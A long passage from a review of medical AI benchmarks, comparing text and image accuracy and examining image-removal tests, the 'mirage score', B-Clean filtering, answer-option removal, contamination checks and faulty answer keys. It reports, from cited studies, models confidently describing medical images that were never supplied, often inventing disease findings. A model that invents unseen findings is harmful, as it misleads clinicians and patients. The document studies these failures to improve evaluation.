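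Question selection probably explains some of the remaining difference. The team discarded questions that earlier AI models answered too reliably or that people found easy, and it applied stricter settings to the text half. It kept about 9% of the original text questions and 18% of the image questions. Zuo and colleagues rightly conclude that direct comparisons between the halves are "not informative".

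The human scores support the same conclusion. Medical students and trainees preparing for their licensing exams scored nearly the same on the text half (42.6%) as on the image half (45.5%). They answered the original versions, before the team added wrong options. The paper argues that the extra options would hardly have affected people, but ten options are presumably harder than five for anyone who is unsure, so the human text score is probably too high.

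Japanese licensing exams provide a better test, because nobody selected the questions for being hard for AI. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, tested 21 models on recent exams for 11 health professions, with 9,905 text-only questions and 2,579 that include images. All 20 models that accept images did worse on the image questions. The size of the gap depends on the profession:

| Exam | Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | GPT-5, text | GPT-5, images |
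|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 98.0% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 92.3% |
| Pharmacist | 96.9% | 93.0% | 96.1% | 90.0% |
| Dentist | 92.2% | 68.0% | 92.9% | 69.3% |
| Occupational therapist | 95.2% | 63.5% | 96.0% | 59.4% |
| Public health nurse | 93.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% | 94.4% |
| Average of all 11 | 95.5% | 79.7% | 95.1% | 78.8% |

GPT-5 scored 37 points lower on image questions than on text questions in the occupational therapists' exam, but slightly higher in the public health nurses' exam, which had only about 36 image questions, judging by the scores. The "image" category includes material as different as a chart of health statistics, a chemical structure and a photograph of a patient's posture. Xun and colleagues warn that the text and image sets contain different questions, so they also test the effect of removing the images. But the two sets share the same exam, language and question style,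 so this gap is harder to dismiss than the one in the MDAgents results.

The Korean exam for physicians resembles the Japanese one. *KorMedMCQA-V* (Choi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.9% on 1,534 five-option questions with images. The average across 51 models was 55.9%, and always choosing the most common answer letter would score 22.4%. When the team combined text and image questions from the same exam years, accuracy on the two kinds differed by 4.0 points on average, with some models doing better on text and others on images. Questions with several images were harder. Gemini 3 Pro scored 97.7% on questions with one image and 87.2% on those with three or more, although only 39 questions had that many.

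### Whether the gap has narrowed

On the original sets, the gap between text and image accuracy has not narrowed much, if at all. GPT-4 scored 17 points lower on PathVQA than on MedQA in 2024, and GPT-5 scored 25 points lower in the tests by Florea and colleagues. After correction for chance, both gaps are about 0.5, because each point on a yes/no set counts for more. The comparison is rough, since the earlier scores rest on 50 questions each and Florea and colleagues removed ambiguous questions from PathVQA. The pattern looks similar on PMC-VQA. GPT-4o scored 90.7% on MedQA and 60.1% on PMC-VQA in the study by Ossowski and colleagues, a gap of 31 points, compared with 26 for GPT-4 in the earlier experiment.

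On physicians' licensing exams, the strongest models are now nearly as accurate on questions with images as on text-only questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.9% on Korean questions with images, about the same as the best scores on MedQA, which has no images. One possible reason is that these questions include a long written case that gives much of the information needed to answer them. The exams are also public, so the models may have seen some of the questions in training.

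These two results are compatible. If newer models have improved more at reasoning than at interpreting images, they should gain most on questions that include a detailed case with the image, and least on questions that give only an image and ask what it shows. The evidence fits this fairly well but is incomplete, because the studies mostly tested models from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 might have better vision.

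There is no good accuracy figure for video yet. The 2024 MedVidQA scores come from a weak model, and newer video benchmarks use surgical recordings and different scoring, so their scores can't be compared directly with MedVidQA's.

### Giving a model the same question in two forms

Isolating the effect of modality requires changing only the form of the input, which several 2026 studies of general-purpose models try to do. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) turned written problems into pictures of the text, and every model did worse on the pictures. The models could solve the written problems and could recover the text from the pictures, but they evidently failed to combine these skills when a problem arrived as an image.

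*TokenSwap* (2026) replaced individual words in questions with images. Replacing one word lowered accuracy by 13.5 points, and replacing several lowered it by around 20. Images take up more of a model's input than the words they replace, but the extra length alone changed accuracy by at most one point. Accuracy fell less for models trained to reason, while changes to the prompt did not help.

*Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared seven models and found that the gap between text and image accuracy varies with the task and the data. It attributes the gap mainly to models being much less likely to reason step by step when a question is shown as a picture. A small amount of extra training raised accuracy on pictures to the level of text or higher. If this also holds in medicine, part of the gap in the tables could come from models reasoning less about images, and that part may be easy to fix.

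This may not hold for medical images. A picture of printed text contains everything the text does, but an X-ray has no written equivalent, and a model has to recognise the disease as well as read. The closest medical comparisons give the model an expert's description of the image. Yao and colleagues did this with radiology cases and Dai and colleagues with chest X-rays, and models did better with the description in both studies.

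Those gains probably overstate the effect of modality, because the expert has already picked out the details that matter. A neutral description written by someone who hasn't seen the diagnosis would be fairer. The comparison should also keep the model, prompt, answer options and scoring the same, and have people answer both versions to show whether the image version is simply harder.

With separate sets of questions and scores around 80%, each set needs about 500 questions to reduce the margin of error on the difference to five percentage points, ten times as many as in the MDAgents experiment. Using the same cases in both forms would reduce that number because each case would be compared with itself.

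## Accuracy when the image is removed

In an image-removal test, a model answers each question once with the image and once without it. The options, answer key and scoring stay the same, so any difference in accuracy comes from the image or from chance. This isolates the effect of the image much better than comparing accuracy on MedQA and PathVQA, which differ in much more than modality.

If a model gets 160 of 200 questions right with the images and 120 right without them, the images add 40 right answers, or 20 percentage points. This is a net gain, because an image can also mislead the model. The images might have corrected 50 wrong answers and made 10 right answers wrong.

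Many studies don't test accuracy with the images removed. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* covers 298 radiology questions and acknowledges that, without such a test, it couldn't separate the contribution of the images from that of the accompanying text.

### NEJM and JAMA questions without their images

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft Research preprint, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran the test on six models. The questions came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and JAMA, and each paired a short case with one or more images.

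| Model | NEJM with images | NEJM without | JAMA with images | JAMA without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 32.6% |

Removing the images lowered the models' accuracy by 8 to 30 points on the NEJM questions but by only 1 to 10 points on the JAMA questions, probably because JAMA cases are long and often describe what the photograph shows.

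The JAMA columns also help show how much Chen and colleagues' text-only version of the JAMA cases lost by leaving out the images. Four of the six models lose between one and four points without the images, so the text-only set is a reasonable test of reasoning from a written case. Both versions are poor tests of whether a model can recognise a skin or eye disease by sight, because one has no images and a model can score 83% on the other without them.

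GPT-4o's accuracy on the NEJM questions fell 30 points when the images were removed, both because it had less information and because it often declined to answer. Declining counts as a wrong answer, though it is arguably the better response when the image is missing.

### Questions that need the picture

Many NEJM questions include clues in the text, so Gu and colleagues also picked out 175 that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Some consist of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each has five options, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

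GPT-5 scored 66.3% on these questions with the images and 37.7% without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 67.4% to 37.1%, and o3 from 61.7% to 37.7%. The margin of error on 175 questions is about seven points, so these three models' scores without images are clearly above chance. Without the images, GPT-4o mostly refused to answer and scored 3.4%.

The question and options must therefore have contained some information about the right answer. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the wrong options with options from unrelated questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the rate expected from guessing. With the images, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because wrong answers that don't match the image are easy to rule out.

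The fall to 20% has two plausible explanations. Exam writers choose wrong options that resemble the right one, so the right answer may be the one with most in common with the rest. Or the question may have been in the model's training data from the web, which would let the model identify it by its options. Replacing the options would remove both advantages, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

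A further test replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that matched a wrong option, so that option became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's barely changed.

Gu and colleagues see the drop in accuracy as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. That may be partly right, but the scores after the swap also show that the models use the images. A model that ignored the image would have kept the original answer and scored close to zero, whereas GPT-5 chose the new answer about half the time. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that the replacement images may have been harder to interpret than the originals. With 40 questions, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

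### The mirage score

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, turned the image-removal test into a single number:

mirage score = accuracy without the image / accuracy with the image

A score of 1 means the images made no difference to accuracy. The team tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three of them medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and the image half of MedXpertQA. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

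These figures look worse than they are because the mirage score includes lucky guesses. Random guessing gets half of yes/no questions right on average. GPT-5 scored 70.9% on PathVQA's closed questions in tests by Florea and colleagues, so guessing at random without the images would give it a mirage score of 0.50 / 0.709 = 0.71 on that set, even if all its real ability came from the images. All the VQA-RAD questions in the mirage study are yes/no, which may partly explain the high scores on medical benchmarks.

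A fairer version subtracts the chance level *c* from both accuracies before dividing:

corrected mirage score = (accuracy without the image − *c*) / (accuracy with the image − *c*)

Asadi and colleagues report how many of the 2,000 MedXpertQA image questions three of the models got right without images. The questions have five options, so *c* is 20%, and both versions of the score follow:

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
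|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 0.49 | 0.31 |

After the correction, the text still accounts for between a third and two-thirds of the models' accuracy above chance, which is a large share for a question set meant to test the reading of medical images.

One of the paper's main claims is that, for every pairing of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. The Gemini 3 Pro row conflicts with this, since the model got 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points with them. On MicroVQA, it also gained more from images (36.7 points) than it scored without them (32.1%). These counts may come from a separate run, but the claim is too strong as it stands.

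A high mirage score also doesn't prove that a model ignored the image. If a case describes a rash in words and shows it in a photograph, a model may use both, but still answer correctly from the text when the photograph is removed. The score measures how much of a benchmark can be solved without images, so a high score still weakens a developer's claim that the benchmark shows the model can interpret images.

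### Inventing the missing image

Results also depend on whether the model detects that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions in 20 categories that ask about a picture, sent them to models without one, and had GPT-5 judge whether the replies acknowledged that the picture was missing or expressed any doubt. On average, the models confidently described the non-existent picture more than 60% of the time. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate of such replies to between 90% and 100% for most models.

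The invented images tend to show disease. The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, a heart trace, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole, 200 times each, without supplying any of the images. Diseases outnumbered normal results for all five, and the common ones included heart attack and melanoma. The prompt misled the model by stating that an image was attached, but a failed upload in a hospital's software could mislead it in the same way.

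Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images in two ways: they either left the image out without comment, or told the model that it had been removed and asked for a best guess. Accuracy was lower with the warning on all three benchmarks they tried. They suggest that a model answering as if an image were present uses patterns in the question that it doesn't use when told to guess. However, the warning also asked the model to give reasons for its choice, which may have affected accuracy, and the team didn't examine the model's internal workings.

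Benchmark builders who try to screen out guessable questions by telling a model to guess will probably miss some. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which suggests that the model had learned something about these datasets in training. The prompts used for the mirage scores name the benchmark, so prompts that don't would probably give lower accuracy without images.

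### A text-only model and the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model that can't accept images, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA with the X-rays removed. ReXVQA is a large chest X-ray benchmark whose questions GPT-4o wrote from radiologists' reports. On its private test questions, the model beat all the large image-reading models in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average score by more than 10%. It also wrote plausible explanations that referred to X-rays it had never received.

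Qwen 2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the test questions. The model must have learned regularities in how the questions and options are written. Asadi and colleagues point to patterns that a language model introduces when it generates questions, which fits how ReXVQA was built. A model that writes hundreds of thousands of questions will tend to phrase right answers a little differently from wrong ones, and 100,000 examples are enough to learn the difference.

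This result undercuts the claim that MedGemma outscored radiologists on ReXVQA by reading X-rays better, since a model can outscore them without any X-rays. It does not show that a small text model knows more radiology than a doctor. Unlike the model, the doctors had no training in the question-writer's habits, and if the human scores are the ones Pal and colleagues published with the benchmark, they come from three trainees.

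### B-Clean, worked through on MedXpertQA

If many questions are answerable without the image, an obvious remedy is to throw them out. Asadi and colleagues call their procedure for this B-Clean. On the MedXpertQA image questions it went as follows:

1. Three models answered all 2,000 questions without images. GPT-5.1 got 877 right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 984 and Gemini 3 Pro 758.
2. The team removed every question that at least one of the models had got right. The three counts add up to 2,619, but the models often succeeded on the same questions, so this removed 1,486 questions (74.3%) and left 514.
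3. The same three models answered the remaining 514 questions with the images.

An optional extra step, which the team skipped, trains a text-only model on the discarded questions and then removes whatever else it can answer.

The next table gives the accuracy with images before and after. The middle column follows from the other two.

| Model | All 2,000 questions | The 1,486 removed | The 514 kept |
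|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 87% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 75% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 74% | 41.1% |

B-Clean removed 77.0% of the questions in MicroVQA and 75.3% of those in MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark. On the remaining 240 MicroVQA questions, the models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% when given the images.

B-Clean removed three-quarters of MedXpertQA, but some of those questions may still test vision, because models can answer correctly by luck. If three models guessed independently on a five-option question, at least one would be right 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time, so B-Clean would remove about half of a benchmark even if every question required the image. On a yes/no benchmark it would remove seven questions in eight, and each additional model would increase the share removed.

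A rough calculation can separate questions that are answerable without the image from lucky guesses. Suppose the models guess blindly on every question that needs the image. If their guesses are independent, about half of the 2,000 questions must be answerable without the image to produce the 1,486 removals (74%). If the three models always make the same guess, the share is about two-thirds.

The procedure kept only questions that all three models had got wrong without the images, so the scores on them do not measure the models' true ability to read medical images. Some of those questions are hard for any reader, and some may have a faulty answer key. But a model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on them, so Gemini 3 Pro's 52.3% means that it used the images to answer many questions it had got wrong from the text alone.

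Asadi and colleagues accept that the cleaned scores can only be used to compare the models that took part in the cleaning. They report that rankings changed on two of the three benchmarks. On MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, with a gap of 0.4 points before cleaning and 2.0 after, which is within the margin of error for 514 questions. The change on MMMU-Pro is more convincing, because GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by eight points on the full set and trailed it by about one on the cleaned set.

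### MedQA-MM and the sources of the clues

*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to MedQA, investigated which clues models use. The team audited 7,706 questions from six medical image sets, including the NEJM and JAMA questions, MedXpertQA's image half and Yao and colleagues' MedThinkVQA, and withheld different parts of the input in turn. The scores are averages over 13 setups of open-weight models.

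| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

The second row gives a mirage score of 0.86. In the last row, the models had no patient information, question or image, but they still did better than guessing, which would get around 20% on most of these sets. A program that the team trained on only the answer options and some information about where each question came from scored 57.8% on MedThinkVQA, where chance is 20.0%, and 51.7% on the JAMA questions, where chance is 25.0%.

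Wang and colleagues checked that specific clues affected the models by removing one clue at a time from questions and comparing accuracy before and after. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and evening out the options lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points over 101 questions when they removed a telltale reference to a place, direction or range from the right option. It fell by 3.5 points when they rewrote wrong options that stood out through words such as "always" or "never".

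GPT-5.4 wrote the edits, and rewriting an option can make it more plausible as well as longer, so accuracy may have dropped partly because the questions became harder. The team partly addressed this by tracking which options models chose instead. After the length edits, models chose the edited wrong option 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often, as would be expected if length or detail had drawn them to the edited option.

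Images can also contain such clues. Among 13,940 images, the team's software flagged 4,970 with arrows, boxes or other markings. When the team erased these marks from 200 cases, GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy fell by 3.6 points and one Qwen 3.5 model's by 3.8, while other models mentioned the marks but lost little accuracy. In another 65 cases, text within the image revealed or nearly revealed the answer. In an image-removal test, all of this counts as a contribution from the image, although following an arrow to a tumour takes less skill than finding the tumour.

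Wang and colleagues then built a cleaner set, also called MedQA-MM, by filtering and repairing questions from three of the six sources. Of 4,432 candidates they kept 1,000. The change in scores is dramatic:

| What the model received | Six original sets | MedQA-MM |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
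| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

The 5.2% reflects an extreme form of the selection effect seen in B-Clean. If a question gives no clue without its image, a model should still guess right about one time in five. A score far below that is possible only because the filter tended to keep questions that models get wrong without the image. The set is therefore harder than a random sample of clue-free questions, and its 26.6% with full input does not estimate how well models read medical images in general.

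This kind of filter can also raise the share of flawed questions. Wang and colleagues classified 70 wrong answers to questions from the new set by main cause. The most common cause, in 29 cases, was a problem with the question or its data. Models reasoned badly in 21 cases and misread the image in 15. The sample is small and the team doesn't extrapolate from it, but it suggests that some of the remaining questions are hard because the questions or their data are flawed.

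### Written findings, X-rays or both on MIMIC-CXR

In Dai and colleagues' MIMIC-CXR test, which requires every label to be right, GPT-4o did better with the radiologist's written findings than with the X-ray. The team also gave the systems both inputs together, which should work at least as well as the better of the two alone.

| System | Written findings | X-ray | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
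| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.5% | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| Several GPT-4o agents in debate | 59.0% | 42.5% | 16.0% |
| MDAgents with GPT-4o | 54.0% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Every system in the table scored lower with both the text and the X-ray than with the text alone. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the differences are within the margin of error, which is about seven points for 200 cases, and Dai and colleagues drew a new random sample for every test. The debating agents' fall from 59.0% to 16.0% is far too large to be chance. Poor image reading is also an unlikely explanation, because the same agents scored 42.5% with the X-ray alone. Long exchanges between agents could easily add an extra label, and under this scoring one extra label makes the whole answer wrong.

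The labels came from radiologists' reports, so the written findings nearly repeat the answer key. Their advantage is therefore little evidence of how often a model could answer correctly without the image in practice. The test does suggest that these 2025 systems could not reliably ignore an image that added no information.

Dai and colleagues ran the same comparison on brain scans from people with normal cognition, mild impairment or dementia. GPT-4o classified 80.1% of cases correctly from psychological and cognitive test results, 12.8% from the scans alone and 83.1% from both. The images were three slices from the middle of each 3D scan, shrunk to a small size, and doctors rely heavily on cognitive tests to diagnose dementia. When the team added three solved examples to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy from the scans alone rose to 57.3%, so the original score was a poor measure of what the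 model could get from them.

### When accuracy without the image is legitimate

Doctors also have expectations before they look at an image. If a tall, thin man of 20 has sudden chest pain and can't catch his breath, a collapsed lung is a strong possibility even before an X-ray. A model that knows how common diseases are, and in whom, should do better than chance on image questions that describe the patient. Asadi and colleagues similarly suggest that medical benchmarks are easier than other benchmarks to answer without the images because medicine depends so much on statistics.

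If a careful doctor could name the right disease in 60% of such cases from the description alone, and in 95% with the X-ray, the doctor's mirage score would be 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. That is not far below the average for the models, even though the doctor used the image well. None of the three studies that removed images on a large scale gave doctors the same questions without the images, so there is no human mirage score for comparison. Testing doctors this way is probably the most useful missing experiment.

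Wang and colleagues accept that whether a detail is a clue or a shortcut depends on the question. A patient's age can be necessary to the diagnosis in one case and accidentally give away the answer in another, and an arrow may only mark what the question is about. Deleting all such details would make the questions less like medical practice.

But knowledge of disease can't explain all of the accuracy without images. It doesn't help a model that receives only the answer options, since there is no patient to reason about. It would help only a little on Gu and colleagues' 175 questions, which clinicians chose because the text didn't reveal the answer. The ReXVQA model also needed little medical knowledge, because it had been given 100,000 examples of how the questions are phrased. But on the JAMA cases, most of the accuracy without images probably reflects legitimate reasoning from a detailed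 history.

### Newer models

The clearest sign of progress comes from the two Google models in the mirage study.

| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without images | Gemini 3 Pro, without images | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with images | Gemini 3 Pro, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedXpertQA images | 49.2% | 37.9% | 65.9% | 77.8% |
| MicroVQA | 44.9% | 32.1% | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| MMMU-Pro | 49.6% | 44.6% | 68.0% | 81.0% |

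Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor with images and lower without them on MicroVQA, MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA. The gain from having the image therefore roughly doubled on MicroVQA and MMMU-Pro and more than doubled on MedXpertQA. On the questions left after B-Clean, Gemini 3 Pro beat its predecessor by 13 points on MedXpertQA but by only one point on MicroVQA, where neither model did much better than chance.

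The results for OpenAI's models are harder to interpret. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, accuracy on the NEJM questions rose by 14 points with images and by 30 points without them. GPT-4o often refused to answer without an image, which lowered its score, so the larger rise may not mean that images became less important or that most of the progress was in reasoning from text. If GPT-5 had refused as often, the gain from images would look much larger. Counting refusals separately from wrong answers would show how much of the change is real, and would avoid penalising a model for the safest response to a missing scan.

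## Answer options, memorised questions and wrong answer keys

Scores on text benchmarks fall sharply when researchers remove the answer options. Scores can also change without any change in medical ability if a model saw the questions in training or if the answer key contains mistakes. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested for all three effects in 2026.

Their 3,076 questions include the full test sets of MedQA and PubMedQA, 303 MedBullets questions and 1,000 from MedMCQA, a set of mostly single-fact questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They picked a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers and added two open-weight models to check the effect of size. The figures below are for the twelve paired models unless stated otherwise.

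Each model answered the questions in the usual multiple-choice form, then answered them without seeing the options, and finally tried to write each question from its options alone. The last two tasks leave out PubMedQA, whose options are always yes, no and maybe, so they use 2,576 questions.

### Answering without the options

In the second task, models answered in their own words. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the tested models, judged whether each answer matched the key. Mean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. The falls in the table were calculated from unrounded scores.

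| Model | With options | Without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.8% | 65.9% | 23.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 89.6% | 60.7% | 28.9 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 84.9% | 57.1% | 27.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 83.3% | 46.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 30.1% | 32.6 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 86.1% | 48.5% | 37.6 |
| MedGemma 4B (medical) | 78.8% | 38.8% | 40.0 |
| Mean of all twelve | 82.3% | 50.9% | 31.3 |

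The options also hid differences between models. On MedQA, Qwen 3.5 9B was 2.8 points behind Qwen 3.7 Plus with the options and 15.0 points behind without them.

Nananukul and Kejriwal correctly conclude that a large part of a multiple-choice score measures the ability to use the options. But the 31 points have several causes, not all of them flaws in the models.

An accuracy of 82.3% on four-option questions gives a chance-corrected score of (0.823 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.76, so lucky guesses account for about six points of the accuracy.

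Free text is also a stricter test because many of these questions make little sense without their options. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a particular milk tooth, but many statements about that tooth are true. When a MedQA question asks for the best next step in a patient's care, the key gives the best of the four steps listed. A model that isn't shown the options may suggest another sensible step and be marked wrong. The fall was largest on MedMCQA (35.6 points, against 28.7 on MedQA and 28.4 on MedBullets), perhaps partly for this reason.

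The judge seems reliable at comparing an answer with the key. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the right option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. A licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 other verdicts, agreed with 49 and called one borderline. The veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections in the sample, but with so few, the true share of wrongful rejections could still be about 12%, which would account for another six points of the fall. The review also gives little evidence of how many rejected answers were medically sound but different from the key.

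Some models probably reasoned less when the answer options were removed. Qwen 3.5 9B used 17.6 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on the multiple-choice questions and 1.4 million without the options. MedGemma 27B used about 180 tokens per question without the options, including the question itself, so it can't have written much reasoning. Those two models and MedGemma 4B, which used about 200, had the three largest falls in accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the options, but a lack of written reasoning would explain the MedGemma results just as well.

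The 50.9% therefore probably underestimates what these models know. Even so, the best model scored 76.5% on MedQA without the options and 94.7% with them, and doctors seeing a patient are not given four possible diagnoses to choose from.

### Replacing the right option

*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a gentler test that kept the multiple-choice format. It replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 questions. Six models answered both versions and were told to reason step by step.

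| Model | Original questions | Right option replaced | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |
| Mean of all six | 89.2% | 62.5% | 26.7 |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26.5 and 36.8 points. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model lost how much. The published confidence intervals don't fit a set of 68 questions. Their limits are all multiples of 1/74, so they probably come from an earlier, 74-question version.

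Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions, so the fall points to pattern matching. This is too strong, because the changed questions are also harder. To choose "None of the other answers", a model must be confident that all three remaining options are wrong, whereas the original only requires picking the best of four. If a question asks for the most likely diagnosis, one of the remaining three may seem likely enough to choose. Exam writers also rarely make "none" the right answer, so test-takers learn to avoid it. Doctors would probably lose some points too, but the study did not test any.

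The two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. Most leading models now reason this way, so they would probably lose less than the 2025 average, but nobody seems to have repeated the test on them.

Smaller changes to the options also affect scores. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) ran 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and shuffled the options between runs. On one set of 100 questions, Grok 4's scores differed by 11 points between runs with shuffled options and by 2 points when the order stayed the same. GPT-5.1's differed by 5 points with shuffling and 3 without. Adding a fifth option to the MedBullets questions and shuffling the options lowered some models' scores considerably, and smaller models' scores fell more. Chen and colleagues' finding that shuffling MedBullets options barely affected GPT-4 therefore doesn't hold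 for every model.

### Writing the question from its options

A model may also score well because its training data included benchmark questions or answers, which is called contamination. Contamination is hard to rule out for question sets that have been on the web for years, and developers rarely publish their training data.

The third task in the 2026 study tests for signs of memorisation. A model is given the four answer options and a hint about the type of exam, and has to write the original question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judges whether the new question tests the same thing as the original. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 25.9% of questions, Qwen 3.7 Plus about as often, and Llama 3.1 8B on 9.3%.

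Models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Their multiple-choice accuracy averaged 88.4% on those questions and 81.0% on the rest, a gap of 7.4 points. Without the answer options, the gap was 14.5 points (62.9% against 48.4%).

This looks like contamination, but the effect on scores is small. If the models had done no better on the reconstructed questions than on the others, mean accuracy would have been 81.0% instead of 82.3%. For every model, most correct answers were to questions it could not reconstruct. Depending on the model, questions answered correctly but not reconstructed made up 56% to 71% of the total, and questions both answered correctly and reconstructed made up 7% to 25%.

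A model can also reconstruct a question it hasn't memorised. The options of MedQA's ALS question, for example, include the genes SOD1 and SMN1, which hint at a disease of the nerve cells that control movement. Two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 checked 120 successful reconstructions, and both rated 107 as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge. Neither run found a reconstruction with a distinctive detail from the original question. The absence of such details is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the prompt told models to write a minimal question without inventing details about the patient.

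Comparing different models on the same question is a better check. When Nananukul and Kejriwal did this, models that could reconstruct a question were no more likely to answer it correctly than models that could not (an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no difference). The 7.4-point gap therefore seems to arise mainly because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct. The odds ratio is reported in the supplement, and it is evidence against the main text's description of the gap as a memorisation effect.

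### Completing a half-finished question

Another approach is to give a model the first half of a question and see whether it can continue word for word. Nananukul and Kejriwal did this with 180 questions. Sometimes they named the dataset and asked for the exact wording, and sometimes they described the text only as a medical exam question. Naming the dataset made almost no difference to how closely the output matched the original (22.4 against 22.3 on a 100-point scale of word overlap). Only 14 of 4,320 completions came close to the original wording.

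*Medical Agents Bench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test, called MELD, on older models. OpenAI's models reproduced little of the original text, but DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B matched it much more closely. Some models reproduced over 95% of the characters in questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two general-knowledge tests with medical sections. The 2026 study did not use those tests, so the two studies don't conflict, but the older result shows that some models have memorised public benchmark questions verbatim.

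A close match is strong evidence that a model has seen a question, but a poor match is only weak evidence that it hasn't. A model could have learned the right answer from a web page that discusses the case in other words. It might also recognise a complete question that it can't reproduce from half the text or from the options. The 2026 results therefore make it unlikely that models recite MedQA from memory, but they don't show that the set is free of contamination. Newly written questions would give stronger evidence. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend releasing them on a schedule and reporting separate scores for those that appeared after a model's training ended.

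### Faulty questions and disputed keys

Several teams have used very different methods to look for mistakes in the questions and answer keys. Warner and colleagues asked a practising physician to review samples from four sets, including MedQA and PubMedQA. The paper gives examples but no error rate.

The MedQA examples refer to a photograph of a woman's nails, the heart trace of a man with chest pain, and the summary of a study, all of which are missing. MedQA therefore has the same fault as MedBullets, though the paper doesn't show how many questions are affected.

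The PubMedQA examples are worse, but they probably don't affect scores. One is "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?" This looks like a training question that a program made from an ordinary title, and the test set contains no questions made that way.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse figure for MedQA. Two clinicians answered each of 319 questions with internet access, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 questions (30%), neither clinician chose the answer in the key.

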